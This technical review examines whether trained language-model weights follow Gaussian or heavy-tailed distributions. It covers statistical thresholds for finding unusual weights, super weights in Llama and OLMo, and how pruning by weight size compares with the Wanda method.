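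For each type of matrix in Pythia, they also sorted the singular values into ten equal groups, set one group to zero throughout the model, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth always made predictions much worse. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt predictions more than removing groups from the middle. The smallest tenth contributes less to the total size of the weights than any other group, so this result is strong evidence against treating small singular values as noise.

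Their claim that BERT's smallest singular values become important only through fine-tuning is less secure. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values and then fine-tuned the model on a question-answering task, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. However, the model could adapt to the deletion only when fine-tuning came second, and that alone could explain at least part of the difference in accuracy.

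Staats and colleagues also describe the attention output matrices as close to their random starting state. This is true of the spectrum's shape, but in Ding's comparison the weights themselves ended up far from their starting values. A matrix can change almost completely and still have a spectrum like that of independent weights.

Random weights can also be essential to a network. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then removed singular values from the first two layers until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50%, but the frozen one fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use the particular random weights in the first two. A drop in accuracy after removing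 weights therefore doesn't show that training put information into them.

### A Gaussian model with correlations

A zero model can be Gaussian without assuming that the weights are independent. Hirst and Ramgoolam fitted a correlated Gaussian model of this kind to their MNIST networks, using 1,000 runs from Gaussian starting weights and 1,000 from uniform ones. The networks had three hidden layers of ten units and no biases, and trained for 50 epochs. Average accuracy was 89% from Gaussian starting weights and 90% from uniform ones.

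A fully general Gaussian model of a 10 × 10 matrix needs 100 means and 5,050 numbers for the variances and covariances, too many to estimate from 1,000 runs. Hirst and Ramgoolam assumed that renumbering the rows and columns together leaves the distribution unchanged, which reduces the model to 13 parameters. They can be calculated from the averages of 13 sums over the matrix. Two are sums of weights, along the diagonal and over the whole matrix. The other eleven are sums of products, such as

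$$\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2, \qquad \sum_{ijk} W_{ij}W_{ik}, \qquad \sum_{ijkl} W_{ij}W_{kl}.$$

The first of these measures the size of the weights, the second also depends on how weights in the same row vary together, and the third is the square of the sum of all the weights. Because the numbering of units on each side is arbitrary, five parameters should be enough for a matrix between two hidden layers: one mean, one variance, and three covariances, for pairs of weights that share a row, a column, or neither.

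Before training, the 13 sums agreed with the values expected for independent Gaussian weights to within about one standard error on average. After training from Gaussian starting weights, they were 64 standard errors away on average, ranging from 8 to 372. From uniform starting weights, the average was 234. The departure was largest in the last matrix, where the runs with Gaussian starting weights averaged 110 standard errors, compared with 25 in the first matrix analysed.

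Much of this is growth in the size of the weights. Hirst and Ramgoolam compared the trained weights with the Gaussian from which training started, without refitting its width. The figure of 372 refers to the sum of squared weights in the last matrix, which rose from 10 to 27. An independent Gaussian with a larger $\sigma$ would match that sum.

The published averages also allow an estimate of the correlations between weights after accounting for the weights' growth and a small shift in their mean. In the last matrix, the average correlation was about −0.04 for pairs of weights in the same row and 0.02 for pairs in the same column. The negative correlation is dozens of standard errors from zero, so the weights are not independent, but the dependence is much weaker than 372 standard errors would suggest. Stronger correlations of opposite sign could still cancel out in these averages.

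### The 39 higher-order checks

The mean and covariances of a Gaussian determine all its other averages. For example, a Gaussian weight with mean zero must satisfy $E[w^4] = 3E[w^2]^2$. Hirst and Ramgoolam used their 13 fitted parameters to predict 39 further averages, 15 of sums of products of three weights and 24 of sums of products of four. All 39 predictions for the trained weights were off by much less than one standard deviation, for every layer and both kinds of starting weights.

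This criterion is about 32 times looser than the one that independent Gaussian weights failed. It uses the standard deviation between single runs, which is $\sqrt{1000}$ times larger than the standard error used in the earlier comparison, where results were averaged over 1,000 runs. A prediction that is off by 0.2 standard deviations passes easily, even though it is off by more than six standard errors.

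It is possible to work out what the criterion allows. For independent Gaussian weights in an $N \times N$ matrix, the sum of fourth powers has mean $3N^2\sigma^4$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{96}\,N\sigma^4$. An error of one standard deviation in the prediction is therefore equivalent to an excess kurtosis of

$$\frac{\sqrt{96}}{N} \approx \frac{9.8}{N}.$$

With $N = 10$ this is 0.98, about the value for a Student-t distribution with $\nu = 10$, so the small matrices could have had noticeably heavy tails and still counted as a good fit.

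The runs with uniform starting weights test whether training makes weights Gaussian, as Conjecture proposed. Before training, the prediction for the sum of fourth powers was by far the worst, as expected for a uniform distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. By the same kind of calculation, the error would be about five standard deviations. During training, the error quickly fell to well below one standard deviation. Training therefore largely removed the flat shape of the starting distribution in these small networks, but the test is too imprecise to show how close the weights came to a Gaussian.

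Hirst and Ramgoolam repeated the experiment with wider hidden layers and analysed the one square matrix between them. In the wider layers (the widest had 160 and 640 units), the model failed on two of the 39 averages, the sum of cubes and the sum of fourth powers. Both depend only on the values of single weights, not their positions in the matrix, so the failures are stronger evidence of skewed or non-Gaussian individual weights than of a kind of correlation missing from the model.

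They conclude that the Gaussian model becomes less suitable as networks grow. The criterion also becomes much stricter, however:

| Width | Average accuracy | Excess kurtosis equal to one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.9% | 0.98 |
| 40 | 96.7% | 0.24 |
| 160 | 97.8% | 0.06 |
| 640 | 98.0% | 0.015 |

If the weights had an excess kurtosis of 0.1 at every width, the model would appear to fit well at width 10 and badly at width 640. The growing errors are good evidence that the weights of wide layers are not exactly Gaussian, but they don't show that wide layers are less Gaussian than narrow ones. Showing that would require reporting the kurtosis at each width.

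Penalising large weights had a smaller effect. In ten-unit layers with such a penalty, most predictions remained good, but the errors for the same two sums grew, and some exceeded one standard deviation.

### Replacing trained weights with fresh Gaussian draws

A statistical model of the weights can match many averages and still omit what the network needs to work. A stricter test is to draw new weights from the model, put them in the network and measure its accuracy. Si, Jiang and Shen tried this with independent Gaussian weights in a language model, and performance collapsed even though they had tuned the spread. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, drew correlated Gaussian weights instead and kept most of the accuracy.

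Their model treats the incoming weights of each unit, one row of the matrix, as an independent draw from a Gaussian with covariance matrix $C$. The rows are independent of one another, but the weights within a row are correlated. A trained matrix then has the form

$$W = G\,C^{1/2},$$

where $G$ contains independent standard Gaussian numbers. Directions in which $C$ is large are those to which the layer responds strongly. The name "rainbow" refers to this uneven, or "coloured", covariance, by contrast with the "white" noise of independent weights.

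The layers can't be redrawn separately. A new first layer has different units from the old one, so the second layer's covariance no longer refers to the right inputs. Guth and colleagues therefore built each new network in order:

1. Draw new weights for the first layer from its fitted Gaussian.
2. Run the training images through the new layer and find the rotation that best matches its outputs to those of the trained network.
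3. Apply this rotation to the covariance of the next layer, and draw that layer's weights.
4. Repeat through all the layers, then rotate the trained network's final classifier in the same way.

They applied this to a network with seven hidden layers that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. At the largest width they tried, the redrawn network reached 85%, or 89% if they retrained the final classifier. Redrawing changed almost every weight, so the exact values of single weights mattered much less than their covariance within each layer and the alignment between layers.

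This loss of accuracy nearly doubled the error rate, from 8% to 15%. Most methods that use similar fixed, untrained features score below 83%, which suggests that the learned covariances contribute something. But Guth and colleagues acknowledge that another group reached 90% with an untrained method based on infinitely wide convolutional networks. A better control would redraw the same network's weights independently and retrain only its classifier.

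The fitted covariances are also relevant to the debate over heavy-tailed spectra. In the sixth layer, more than 25% of the squared singular values could lie outside the Marchenko–Pastur range. After Guth and colleagues divided out the covariance, leaving only $G$, the share fell to 8% in that layer and was 2% in the second and 4% in the fourth. Most of the departure therefore came from correlations between weights rather than power-law tails in the weights themselves. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, they could restrict a 128-unit layer's weights to about 30 leading directions without losing accuracy.

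In this network, training mostly amplified the initial weights. When Guth and colleagues tracked the weights along the main directions of the final covariance, the weights grew, but their pattern across units barely changed. Dividing out the final covariance approximately recovered the random starting matrix. This kind of amplification can also preserve a bell shape, because stretching a Gaussian matrix along fixed directions leaves each weight Gaussian. It is unlikely to fully explain the bell shape in language models, since Pythia's final weights resemble their starting values much less.

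The result also depends on an unusual architecture, which used fixed, hand-designed filters to detect edges and textures and learned only how to combine their outputs. Ordinary convolutional networks learn the filters too, and these become selective for particular orientations and scales, which a single Gaussian can't reproduce. Networks with redrawn weights did worse at smaller widths. For networks of the same kind trained on ImageNet, the Gaussian model was inadequate at the widths used in practice. Guth and colleagues connect this failure to the specialised units that other researchers have found in ImageNet networks, and suggest using a mixture of Gaussians instead, so that different groups of units could have different covariances.

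## Setting a threshold between strong and weak connections

A zero model becomes a practical tool once it predicts how many weights should exceed a given size. Someone looking for strong connections can compare that number with the actual count in four steps:

1. Choose one matrix.
2. Estimate $\sigma$ from the body of its distribution.
3. Pick a threshold of $t$ standard deviations and count the weights beyond it on either side of zero.
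4. Subtract the count that a Gaussian would give, $2n\,(1-\Phi(t))$ for $n$ weights, and report the excess.

If the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were Gaussian, about 45,300 would lie beyond $3\sigma$, 1,063 beyond $4\sigma$, 10 beyond $5\sigma$ and 0.03 beyond $6\sigma$. A single weight beyond $6\sigma$ is worth examining, since we would expect only one in about every 30 such matrices by chance. In a model with seven billion weights, we would still expect about 14 beyond $6\sigma$ by chance.

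A threshold of $3\sigma$ is much less useful. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* reports that the average share of weights beyond $3\sigma$ in LLaMA-7B was 0.49%, or about 82,200 in a matrix of this size. That is about 36,900 more than an exactly Gaussian matrix would have, so more than half of the weights beyond the threshold would be expected even if the matrix were Gaussian.

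### Estimating σ from the body

The ordinary standard deviation includes the tails, so heavy tails inflate it and push the threshold outwards. For Student-t weights with $\nu = 5$, it is 20% larger than the $\sigma$ of a Gaussian that matches the body. A simple alternative uses the median size of the weights:

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{median}\,|w|}{0.6745}.$$

Dividing the median absolute weight by 0.6745 gives an estimate of $\sigma$, because half of all Gaussian values lie within $0.6745\sigma$ of zero. The largest weights have no influence on this median. Two other estimates of $\sigma$ come from Ding's middle-80% fit, which gives a Weibull scale of $0.8875\sigma$ for Gaussian weights, and from the curvature of a parabola fitted to the logarithm of the histogram near zero.

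Small errors in the estimate of $\sigma$ matter because Gaussian tails fall steeply. If the estimate is 5% too low, the nominal $5\sigma$ threshold is really at $4.75\sigma$, and 34 Gaussian weights lie beyond it instead of ten. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that a seemingly negligible error in the null model can greatly change the results.

Gene studies show how large the change can be. In *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), the statistician Bradley Efron reanalysed a comparison of 3,226 genes in two groups of breast cancer patients. A standard test identified 107 genes as different when it used the theoretical width for the Gaussian, and none when it used the width estimated from the centre of the histogram. In a study of HIV, the same correction raised the number of genes identified from 22 to 180.

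### The local false discovery rate

An excess shows that a group of weights contains unusual ones, but not which ones they are. For that, Efron (2007), in *Size, power and false discovery rates*, uses a model with two groups. A share $p_0$ of the cases is ordinary, with density $f_0$, and the rest come from some other distribution. If $f$ is the density of all cases together, then the probability that a case of size $z$ is ordinary is its local false discovery rate,

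$$\mathrm{fdr}(z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}.$$

For weights, $z$ is $w/\sigma$ and $f_0$ is the Gaussian. The data give $f$ directly, so we don't have to specify how the unusual weights are distributed. Replacing the densities with counts beyond a threshold gives the average rate for all values beyond it. In a prostate cancer study, for example, Efron expected 2.71 ordinary genes with $z$ above 3.3 and found 28 genes in total, so about a tenth of the 28 were probably ordinary.

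Suppose a matrix has twice the expected count beyond $4\sigma$, or 2,126 weights instead of 1,063. The average false discovery rate is one half, so a weight picked at random from beyond the threshold has an even chance of being ordinary. But if the 1,063 extra weights are spread evenly between $4\sigma$ and $8\sigma$, the local rate falls from 93% just above $4\sigma$ to 62% near $4.5\sigma$ and 13% just above $5\sigma$.

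Efron suggests reporting cases whose local rate is at most 20%. In this example, that means a threshold of about $4.9\sigma$. It selects roughly 840 weights, about 16 of them ordinary, and misses about 240 of the extra weights, which lie closer to the center, among the ordinary ones.

Other evidence about a connection can change whether it counts as strong. Efron calculates that a local false discovery rate of 40% falls to 7% if the chance that a case is unusual, judged before looking at its size, is 50% instead of 10%. A connection between two units already known to work together could reasonably start with a higher probability.

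A gene is null if it is equally active in patients and healthy people, regardless of the histogram's shape. Weights have no such independent criterion, so a weight counts as null if the bell curve can account for it. The local false discovery rate is therefore the probability that a weight belongs to the bell curve, and it doesn't measure whether the network depends on that weight.

### Extreme weights in eight language models

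For each block in eight trained models, Ding divided the largest weight by the 99th percentile of weight size. For a Gaussian, that percentile is at $2.58\sigma$, so multiplying the ratio by 2.58 gives the largest weight's rough size in standard deviations.

| Model | Blocks | Median ratio | Largest ratio | Largest, in $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 40 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 35 |
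| Pythia-410m | 24 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 50 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 8.6 | 31.4 | 81 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 32 | 27.7 | 107.2 | 276 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 17.3 | 23.7 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 17.3 | 40.4 | 104 |
| Gaussian weights | any | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 5.4 to 6.5 |

No Gaussian comes close to these ratios. Mixing matrices of different spread within a block doesn't explain them either, because an equal mix of two Gaussians, one with three times the $\sigma$ of the other, would raise the ratio only from about 2.3 to 2.5.

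The outlier in Pythia-70m grew from 9.8 times the 99th percentile at step 5,000 to 14.3 times, or about $37\sigma$, at the end of training. The Weibull line fitted to the body of the distribution falls off more slowly than a Gaussian, but it still gives a weight that large a probability of only about $10^{-45}$, so the expected number among the 14.2 million weights Ding examined is below $10^{-37}$.

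A single weight would be about a thousandth of a pixel tall on a linear histogram of those 14.2 million weights drawn 500 pixels high. The only visible sign of an outlier would be a horizontal axis that stretches far beyond the bell, and cropping the plot to a few standard deviations removes that too. Conjecture's early statement that GPT-2's weights tend to have no outliers was based on histograms, so it is weak evidence.

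Ding describes the outliers as one or a handful per matrix, but the kurtosis figures suggest there may be more. The most extreme block of Pythia-70m has an excess kurtosis of 197. A block there has about 2.4 million feed-forward and attention output weights, so one weight at $40\sigma$ would add only about 1. Reaching 197 would take roughly a hundred such weights, unless Ding computed the kurtosis over a smaller set. Ding doesn't report how many weights in each matrix lie beyond $6\sigma$, which would settle the question.

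### The weak end and Qwen's suppressed channels

The Gaussian density is highest at zero, and about 134,000 of 16.8 million Gaussian weights lie within $0.01\sigma$ of zero, so a single weight can't be surprisingly small. Unusually weak connections can show up only as more small weights than a Gaussian would produce, or as small weights concentrated in a row or column.

Ding found two separate peaks in the histogram of $\log|w|$ for four of the nine early feed-forward matrices in Qwen2.5-7B that had been flagged for their shape parameter $k$. In block 1, the main peak was near $|w| = 0.01$ and the other near $|w| = 0.001$. The remaining five matrices had a shoulder of small weights instead of a second peak.

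Each of these layers has 18,944 channels. Each channel has a row in a "gate" matrix and a row in an "up" matrix, multiplies the two results, and writes the product out through a column of a "down" matrix. For block 1, Ding put a threshold at the valley between the two peaks, around 0.003 to 0.004, and looked for rows and columns with at least 90% of their weights below it. 5,341 gate rows, 6,636 up rows and 5,402 down columns met this criterion. The three sets had 5,031 channels in common, compared with about 530 expected if the sets were unrelated.

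Ding then split each histogram by channel. The 5,031 suppressed channels formed a single population near 0.001, and most of the others formed the main body. The suppressed channels held 52% to 61% of the weights below the valley. The rest came from partly suppressed channels and the ordinary small weights of the main body.

Ding also reports that no channel in unaffected blocks had more than 3.3% of its weights below the threshold. That comparison is unfair because the threshold for those blocks was 0.0001, about 30 times lower than the valley. An ordinary Gaussian channel with $\sigma = 0.01$ would have 20% to 30% of its weights below the valley. That is still far from 90%, so the finding holds.

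The same surplus appeared in the early blocks of all seven Qwen models with 3 billion or more parameters, but not in four Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters or in nine models from other families. Its cause is unknown. If a channel's weights are ten times smaller than usual in all three matrices, its output should be roughly a thousand times smaller for typical inputs. These channels are therefore good candidates for connections that do little, but confirming this would require switching them off.

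The weak end should be checked first, because a second population of very small weights also distorts the estimate of $\sigma$. If 26.6% of a matrix's weights are ten times smaller than the rest, the median formula gives a $\sigma$ about 39% below that of the main body. A threshold set at $5\sigma$ using this estimate is then only about three times the main body's actual $\sigma$. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, nearly 29,000 ordinary ones would be misclassified as strong connections.

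### Smooth tails have no natural cut

The procedure works best when the unusual weights are separate from the bell-shaped bulk of the distribution. If the tail is smooth, the number of "strong" connections depends almost entirely on the choice of zero model. The table below gives expected counts for 16.8 million weights when each curve has the same median absolute weight. The Student-t counts are higher than in comparisons at equal standard deviation because $\sigma$ is estimated here from the bulk of the distribution.

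| | Gaussian | $\nu = 25$ | $\nu = 10$ | $\nu = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond $3\sigma$ | 45,300 | 91,000 | 185,000 | 388,000 |
| Beyond $4\sigma$ | 1,063 | 7,200 | 33,000 | 128,000 |
| Beyond $5\sigma$ | 10 | 520 | 6,900 | 50,000 |
| Beyond $6\sigma$ | 0.03 | 39 | 1,600 | 22,000 |
| Largest weight | $5.4\sigma$ | $7.5\sigma$ | $14\sigma$ | $47\sigma$ |

If the median feed-forward matrix in Ding's survey follows the $\nu = 25$ curve into its tail, it has about 520 weights beyond $5\sigma$. With a Gaussian zero model, 98% of them count as discoveries, but with the Student-t there is no excess. Both calculations are correct, and we can't use the weights to choose between them, since a weight at $5.1\sigma$ differs only slightly from one at $4.9\sigma$.

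Efron's 2008 paper discusses the same problem. When true effects range continuously from nothing to very large, they don't divide naturally into null and non-null cases, so he suggests estimating the size of each effect instead of testing it. He also shows that with a more flexible zero model, a case must be more extreme to count as interesting, because the model treats more of the data as ordinary. Similarly, a Student-t fitted to all the weights can treat the outliers that someone wants to find as ordinary. Fitting it only to the body of the distribution avoids this but leaves the tail uncertain, since changing $\nu$ from 25 to 10 changes $k$ by less than 2% but changes the expected count beyond $5\sigma$ thirteenfold.

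A gap in the tail is better evidence of a separate group of strong weights than an excess of large weights is. In a block of 200 million weights, a Student-t distribution with $\nu = 5$ would put the largest weight at about 20 times the 99th percentile. This is close to the medians for Qwen and OLMo in Ding's table, so those ratios alone don't rule out a smooth, very heavy tail. But such a tail would also include many weights between the bulk and the largest values. Among Pythia-70m's 14.2 million weights, it would put well over a thousand beyond $10\sigma$, whereas Ding describes a few isolated points.

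Compression methods can choose a threshold to fit a storage limit. In *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales*, Abdalla, Hussein and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each matrix from its mean, its standard deviation and a chosen share of "salient" weights, which they adjust to minimise rounding error within the limit. They use 4 bits for each salient weight and 1 bit for each of the others, so their average of 1.03 bits per weight implies that about 1% are salient. This is sensible for storage, but about 1% of the weights in a matrix of pure Gaussian noise would also lie more than $2.58\sigma$ from the mean, so passing such a threshold is not evidence that a connection is unusual.

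### Rows and columns of unequal size

Suppose every row of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is perfectly Gaussian, but one row in ten has twice the standard deviation of the others. About 13,700 weights then lie beyond $5\sigma$, instead of the ten expected if all rows had the same standard deviation. All but about two of the 13,700 are in the wide rows, and none is unusual for its row.

*Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) gives an example from brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, compared at 15,443 locations. A combined test found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate tests found 281 in the front half and none in the back. Combining the two halves, which have different zero models, had created the nine findings in the back and hidden others in the front. In his *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron adds that the cases an investigator supplies should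 not always all be tested together.

Dividing each row by its own $\sigma$ removes the false connections. A row of 4,096 weights is enough to estimate $\sigma$ to within about 2%. The division also discards differences in size between rows, but these describe whole units and can be partly arbitrary. In Qwen's feed-forward layers, multiplying a channel's up row by ten and dividing its down column by ten makes every weight in that row look ten times stronger without changing the layer's output.

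Comparing weights within a column can also reveal outliers that stand out less in the whole matrix. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Paria and colleagues looked for columns whose largest weight was at least 1,000 times the column's median size. In a Gaussian column of 4,096 weights, that ratio would be about six. Without using any input text, the rule recovered the published positions of super weights (single weights whose removal badly damages a model) in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. Ren and colleagues do not say how many other columns passed, so the result doesn't show how often the rule flags harmless weights.

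### Shuffled and initial weights as zero models

Shuffling a matrix can test whether large weights cluster, but not whether a weight is too large. If 520 weights beyond $5\sigma$ fell at random among 4,096 rows, some row would contain four or more of them in only about one shuffle in 25. A row with ten would be clear evidence of structure, even if a Student-t distribution explains the total number of large weights. The overlap of Qwen's suppressed channels is similar evidence, because it concerns where the small weights are rather than how many there are.

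The initial checkpoint can show whether an outlier came from training, but its $\sigma$ makes a poor threshold. Pythia-410m's attention output weights grew so much during training that about 52% of them would be beyond five starting standard deviations. It works better to compare the initial and trained weights one at a time, or to rescale both histograms to the same $\sigma$ first. Pythia-70m had no outliers after the first step, so its outliers came from training. Of the twelve models Ding studied, only the five Pythia models have a released starting checkpoint.

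### Weights below the threshold

A weight that doesn't stand out is not necessarily noise. In the prostate study, Efron estimated that about 7% of the 6,033 genes, or 422, were truly different in cancer patients, but only 51 genes met the 20% cutoff. Most of the other differing genes were too close to the centre of the histogram to distinguish from the ordinary genes.

Setting a threshold is even harder for weights, because learned information may not be confined to a small separate group. Efron's method assumes that most cases near zero are null. That is reasonable for genes, since most have nothing to do with a given disease, but whether it holds for weights is much of what an interpreter wants to find out. A pattern that moves every weight by $0.16\sigma$ can dominate a matrix's largest singular value while pushing almost no weights across a threshold.

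A weight can also be small but precisely determined by the data. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) divides each weight by its own standard error, an estimate of how much it would vary if the training data were drawn again:

$$z_j = \frac{\hat w_j}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat w_j)}.$$

If the true weight is zero, $z_j$ follows a standard Gaussian. A weight of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001 has a $z_j$ of 10, so it is clearly different from zero even if it sits in the middle of its matrix's histogram. A weight of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 has a $z_j$ of only 1, so it is not clearly different from zero even if it lies far out in the tail. Calculating the standard errors requires the training data or something close to it, so having the released matrix alone isn't enough.

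## Whether the largest weights do the most work

An extreme weight matters for interpretability only if the network depends on it. The direct test is to set the weight to zero and measure how much worse the network performs.

In an early study, *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) disabled 48 of the 110 million parameters in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its performance dropped sharply. Those 48 parameters were LayerNorm gains and biases, not connections between units. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an even more extreme case among ordinary connections.

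### One weight in Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues removed one weight, which they call the super weight, from Llama-7B. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and accuracy on seven tasks.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
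| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Some of the 7,000 were larger than the super weight, so a list ranked by size would not have put it first. It sits in row 3968 and column 7003 of the down matrix in layer 2 (counting from zero). Its effect develops in four steps:

1. The gate and up matrices produce an unusually large value in channel 7003.
2. The super weight multiplies this value and writes the product to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Every other channel also writes to that coordinate, but one product dominates the sum:
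$$y_{3968} = \sum_k W_{3968,k}\,x_k \approx W_{3968,7003}\,x_{7003}.$$
3. Later layers add their own outputs to the residual stream without erasing this value, which keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation.
4. In the final prediction, the effect is to make very common words and punctuation less likely.

Removing the super weight shrank the super activation by 75%. It also made "the" about twice as likely, full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

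The weight's influence therefore depends on the large input it receives, since an equally large weight on a channel that is always near zero would have almost no effect.

Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from the lost super activation by removing the weight and restoring the activation by hand. Average accuracy rose to 50.1%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the loss. The real share may be lower, because on two of the seven tasks the published scores after this repair match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, the repair recovered about 31% of the loss.

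### How general super weights are

Yu and colleagues found super weights in models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 families, always in a down matrix and usually in an early layer. Most models had no more than three, and the maximum was six. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions had them in the same positions as the base models.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed known super weights in five models, and all five broke down. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to about 42,000. In five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the down-projection matrices. This had no effect, even though the largest weights in one of these models reached 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

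The experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that some language models lack this weakness. The known super weights came from a search for spikes in the activations, while the second group came from a ranking by size. The five unharmed models may have super weights that a search for spikes would find. The result better supports the claim that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

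Another of their experiments does suggest that large weights are unusually sensitive as a group. When they trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%. However, the 100 weights probably included the model's two known super weights, which could account for the whole drop, and they ran the random comparison only once.

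Mixture-of-experts models seem less fragile. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, searched several of them for activation spikes and zeroed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text, and it still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, so some of its computation had survived. Its critical weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as indispensable. Wesel suggests that most of these models avoid super weights because their training spreads tokens evenly across experts, but did not test this.

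A network can also learn to do without its super weight. *Superweight Surgery*, a blog post about OLMo-1B, reports that deleting one weight raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. Training a correction to that weight's row for 400 steps, with the model frozen, brought perplexity down to 25.2. The correction spread the repair over tens of other weights in the row instead of restoring the deleted one. This suggests that the model needs a large value at one output coordinate, and that several connections can supply it.

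The post also tentatively suggests that the deleted weight supports a "marine" feature, because deleting it made predictions about lobsters and the North Sea much worse. The choice of test text may explain this result instead, since WikiText-2's validation set opens with an article on the European lobster.

### Keeping only the tail

Si, Jiang and Shen's *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a model that handles images and text, doesn't work with only its largest weights. When they kept only the weights beyond $3\sigma$, or only those beyond $2\sigma$, the model produced nothing but the token that ends a reply. Keeping only the weights within $3\sigma$ also broke it. They give no scores for any version and don't compare the results with removing equally many random weights.

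A calculation for Gaussian weights shows how severe the first test was. If a unit's inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, the variance of its output is proportional to the sum of its squared weights. The deleted weights' share of that sum therefore roughly measures how much signal was lost.

| Share of weights removed, smallest first | Cut-off | Share of squared size removed |
|---|---|---|
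| 50% | $0.67\sigma$ | 7% |
| 65% | $0.93\sigma$ | 17% |
| 90% | $1.64\sigma$ | 56% |
| 95.4% | $2\sigma$ | 74% |
| 99.7% | $3\sigma$ | 97% |

A weight at $3\sigma$ contributes 36 times as much variance as one at $0.5\sigma$, but large weights are so rare that the body of the distribution contributes far more in total.

Removing 95% of a model's weights at once breaks the model, even when the weights are chosen by a much better method than ranking by size. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this to LLaMA-2-7B using two methods that take the model's inputs into account. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to more than 5,000 with both.

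The LLaVA result therefore shows that this model needs many of the weights in the bell-shaped part of the distribution, but not that any particular one matters or that training stored information in them. Staats and colleagues froze two layers at their random starting values and found that later layers can learn to depend on such weights. A more informative test would replace the weights within $2\sigma$ with new Gaussian draws of the same spread. If the model failed just as badly, the weights' exact values would matter, not just their presence.

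The opposite failure, when only the body remained, may have come from losing a single weight. LLaVA-v1.5-13B is derived from Llama 2 13B, which has a super weight in layer 3. Fine-tuning normally leaves super weights in place, so deleting every weight beyond $3\sigma$ probably removed this one. Repeating the test with that weight kept would show whether the rest of the tail is essential.

### Pruning by size and by contribution

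Pruning sets a chosen share of a model's weights to zero, usually to save memory. This share is called the sparsity. The simplest method removes the smallest weights first, so its success depends on how well a weight's size predicts its importance.

Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also considers what each weight receives. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes the output of unit $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$. Over a sample of text, the overall size of that change is

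$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|,$$

where $\|x_j\|$ is the root of the sum of squares of input $j$. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row. For example, a weight of 0.05 on an input of typical size 0.1 contributes 0.005, while a weight of 0.01 on an input of size 2 contributes 0.02. Pruning by size would remove the second weight first, and Wanda would remove the first.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, compared the two methods without any retraining. These are their perplexities on WikiText-2:

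| Model | Intact | Size, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Size, 65% | Wanda, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.31 | 37,000 | 18.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.47 | 26.24 | 11.33 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 4.99 | 3.91 | 13.73 | 5.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 150.9 | 8.76 | 34,000 | 36.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | 17.91 | 5.29 | 8,300 | 9.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34 | 40.27 | 2.75 | 11,000 | 5.64 |

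A weight's size is a fair guide to its importance in the two larger Llama 2 models and a very poor one in Llama 3.1. In a Gaussian matrix, the smallest 65% of the weights would hold only about 17% of the sum of squared weights, yet deleting the smallest 65% made four of the six models collapse. Some of those small weights must multiply large inputs or otherwise matter much more than their size suggests.

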